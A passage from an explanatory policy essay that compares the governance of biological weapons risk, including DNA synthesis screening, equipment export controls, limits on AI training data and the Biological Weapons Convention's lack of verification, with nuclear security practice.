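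The White House has also moved against some of the research that creates new dangers. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, calling some categories of research "too risky to pursue". His example was dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make an organism more harmful or better at spreading. Such a ban resembles converting a reactor to LEU, because nobody can steal or accidentally release something that no laboratory has made. But the ban is harder to apply, since a regulator can measure enrichment before approving the fuel but often has to guess what an experiment will produce.

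### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After nearly seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main laboratory for biological defence, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines and had helped investigators analyse the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

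The FBI's case against Ivins was never tested in court, and a committee of the National Academies found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from inside the country's own biodefence programme. Guards, fences, export controls and checks on buyers could not have stopped it, because Ivins already had the organism, the equipment and the skill.

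The inventory records would have been little help either. When the Fort Detrick laboratory counted its stocks in 2009, staff found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. The records at Podolsk also did not show a theft of uranium, but better measurements could have revealed it.

A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists that reviewed Ivins's medical history concluded in 2011 that it should have disqualified him from the work. Since 2012, organisations holding the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability before giving them access, and watch for signs of trouble afterwards. In 2024 this requirement applied to 119 of the 230 registered organisations. Nuclear plants use much the same method, and it has the same weakness there, because colleagues may be reluctant to report one another.

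### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesised pieces, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. A register of laboratories that hold dangerous organisms would be less effective if someone could order the DNA to make them instead.

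To screen an order, the company compares it with a database of "sequences of concern" (stretches of DNA linked to dangerous organisms or toxins). It also checks that the customer is real and has a good reason to want the order. Each check makes up for a weakness in the other. Vaccine researchers regularly need dangerous sequences, so a match does not show bad intent, and a respectable university may employ someone who should not have them. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that sellers verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of who received it.

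Screening orders for DNA is close to the American rule on selling enriched uranium, under which the seller must confirm that the buyer's licence covers the material. But most buyers of DNA have no licence, so the company selling it has to decide for itself who is legitimate, and it loses a sale when it says no. Tests in recent years have found gaps in the screening.

Cost is part of the reason. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that some companies did not screen and could therefore undercut those that did. Nuclear suppliers are also tempted to skip checks to undercut competitors, but there are very few of them, and their governments can revoke their licences.

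Benchtop synthesizers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering each length from a supplier. Selling them raises the question that divides the United States and Saudi Arabia over enrichment, which is whether to supply the means of production or only the product. Nuclear exporters control enrichment plants much more strictly than enriched uranium. The newest American policy on synthesizers instead requires the machine to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, a safeguard that centrifuges lack.

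### Who has to screen

American companies began voluntarily screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in the 2000s. The first requirement tied to funding came in April 2024, when the Biden administration told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

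NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which requires people and organisations with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers' performance, which should be a large improvement on companies vouching for themselves. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

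Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not bound. NTI points out that a supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone but does not have to, and that one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. This is a serious gap for a policy against terrorism, because terrorists do not usually have federal funding. The ban on unlicensed enriched uranium applies to everyone, regardless of how they are funded.

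The policy could still help indirectly, by making certified suppliers the normal choice. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. A large group of buyers would then set terms for DNA sellers, whereas in the uranium market a few sellers set the terms for nearly every buyer.

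Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to private orders, and they have unusual support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA. The manufacturers have reason to support a law because it would impose the same costs on rivals that don't screen. The AI companies also have an interest, because better checks on DNA would mean that less depends on their models' refusals.

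Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would require sellers to screen, however the customer is funded. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, counts this proposal among the main signs of international progress. The proposal will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

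Even optimists expect coverage to remain incomplete for some years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers check both orders and customers. It also sets a goal of having 90% of suppliers recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these goals would be a real achievement, but it would still leave a lot of room for failure by the standard of HEU, where one poorly secured store can undo the work of many good ones.

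### Equipment

Controls on equipment most resemble nuclear controls, but they probably achieve the least against a small group. Since 1985, some forty governments have coordinated their export rules through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its lists cover chemicals and organisms as well as equipment.

Biological equipment is hard to control because it has so many other uses. Vaynman and Volpe, whose work Daley summarises, give the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An order for a thousand enrichment centrifuges is suspicious in itself, but someone who orders a fermenter is usually opening a brewery or a drug factory.

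The lists are more useful against governments, which need large amounts of equipment. United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s noticed that the country had imported tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not explain where the nutrient had gone, and in 1995 it admitted to having made biological weapons. The inspectors' method resembled the accounting used for nuclear material, and it worked, but they had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

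### AI models and their training data

AI can affect biological risk in two ways. A chatbot can give advice to someone working in a laboratory, and a specialised model trained on genetic sequences can help design new biological molecules. Scientists have already used published models to design new phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

Chip controls are poorly suited to specialised biological models, which need much less computing than the largest chatbots. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has revoked, set the computing threshold for reporting models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. This applied the graded approach of nuclear security to software, but such a low threshold would soon have covered many university projects.

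Some researchers would rather control the data that models learn from. A proposal published in *Science* in early 2026 would sort biological data into levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. Only vetted users on secure computers could access the small part from which a model might learn what makes a virus more dangerous to people. Some developers have already limited their training data. The Arc Institute in California left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the data for its Evo 2 model.

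The closest nuclear parallel to limits on biological data is the American secrecy law on Restricted Data, and experience with it is not encouraging. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments have far more trouble controlling non-physical assets than physical ones. Data that are already public will stay public, and anyone who has them can add them to a published model later.

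The argument is stronger for data that do not exist yet. The most sensitive data come from long, expensive experiments that relatively few laboratories can do and that governments often fund. A funder can set conditions before the work begins, while the results are still scarce. But people designing vaccines and treatments want the same data, so each restriction slows some of them too. That seems acceptable if the restricted category stays small, though secrecy systems tend to grow.

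### Skill as a barrier

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University examined why biological weapons programmes so often disappointed the governments that paid for them. She argued that the main obstacles were usually a lack of tacit knowledge (the practical skill people acquire by doing the work) and the difficulty of getting specialists in different fields to work together, rather than a lack of material or written information.

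She made the same case at a public discussion in October 2026, which her university's newsletter, The Pandora Report, described in *Biotech's Next Chapter* (2026). Iraq had a state's money and recruited trained virologists, but it wanted to use a bacterium, so they had to spend several years learning bacteriology. She said AI might have helped them, but only as far as they could judge its answers and work out what had gone wrong. Buying the equipment did not make a programme capable either.

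Skill also decays, while HEU practically doesn't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley noted that the Soviet Union's network of plague institutes lost up to 80% of its staff after 1991, and that anyone judging an institute today would need to know which skills survived. Western governments worried that the people who left might sell what they knew, so from 1994 they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, one of the few policies ever aimed at skill itself.

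The history is good evidence that a group of beginners would probably fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but it is much weaker evidence of how a trained professional acting alone would fare. If Ivins sent the letters, he had already acquired the necessary skills over years in his job. Most of the historical cases also date from before 2000, and many techniques that once required an expert are now routine or available as a service.

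Whether AI is lowering the barrier is disputed. Anthropic and OpenAI both added stronger safeguards to leading models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to someone with little training. Edward You, a former FBI agent who spoke alongside Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, agreed with her that the advantage would be limited. Asked by an audience member, neither speaker thought AI companies could capture tacit knowledge by filming laboratory workers. Both may be right about today's models, but governments would be unwise to rely on attackers lacking skill. Nobody can guard that barrier or strengthen it when the threat increases, and governments might not notice it had disappeared until after an attack.

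### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons. It is more ambitious in that respect than the NPT, which left five countries with theirs. But it has no counterpart to the IAEA. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that it has no formal process for inspections or verification. Members are supposed to exchange information every year, and only a little more than half usually do. A support unit of a few people in Geneva handles the paperwork. (Resolution 1540 obliges governments to keep biological weapons from terrorists as well as nuclear ones, but it has no inspectors either.)

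The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, yet it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Defectors began to expose it in 1989. Governments had no way to respond as they did after the IAEA's inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear work, when they gave those inspectors more powers, because the convention had no inspectors.

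A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine, and proposed a formal investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. Even if the accusation had been sound, the United States could have vetoed the investigation as a permanent member of the Council.

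### Why verification failed

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add verification to the treaty. Experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and found that none would be enough on its own, though some combinations might help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's biological defences. Daley adds that governments disagreed about export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen as part of the deal. Much of this was ordinary politics, and a different administration might have accepted a modified text.

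The biology made the politics harder, however. The Biological Weapons Convention bans having organisms of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, but it does not ban any organism outright. IAEA inspectors who find uranium enriched to 60% in a plant declared at 5% have found a violation, whereas an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria in a vaccine laboratory has to judge the scientists' intentions, because the bacteria are expected there. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly said in October that biology often lacks the nuclear field's clear line between beneficial research and weapons work.

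Dual use cannot be the whole explanation, because chemistry is also dual-use and the treaty on chemical weapons has inspectors. Wasil and colleagues write that these inspectors can visit any member at twelve hours' notice, and the member may not refuse. But a chemical arsenal of any military value weighs tonnes and takes years to destroy, so inspectors have something to find. A government with a biological programme can keep small samples and grow more if it decides to.

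A death in Siberia shows how hard it is to establish the facts without inspectors. In October 2026 a technician at the Irkutsk plague institute died of what Russia called pneumonia of unknown origin, and the authorities put nearly 200 people under observation. The Pandora Report describes how specialists tried to work out from abroad what had happened. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought that a weapons-related explanation could not be ruled out. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University thought an undetected laboratory accident and an embarrassed police state much more likely. No organisation has a right to ask to see the Irkutsk institute, whereas in Iran the IAEA can at least report which sites it has asked to see and been refused.

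Verification is nevertheless under discussion again. Members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty in 2022. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system, but he did not say how that would work. The members are due to meet again in Geneva in December 2026. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks some means of verification is essential. Koblentz doubts that Russia would accept stronger rules under President Putin, and favors putting more effort into tracing outbreaks to their source and defending against them.

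Defence is more useful against a disease outbreak than against a nuclear explosion. Doctors can detect an outbreak, isolate patients and use vaccines or drugs. A government that does this well reduces the damage whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has one chapter on prevention, including DNA screening and data controls, and four on detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it, responding and recovering. A similar book on nuclear terrorism would give most of its chapters to prevention.
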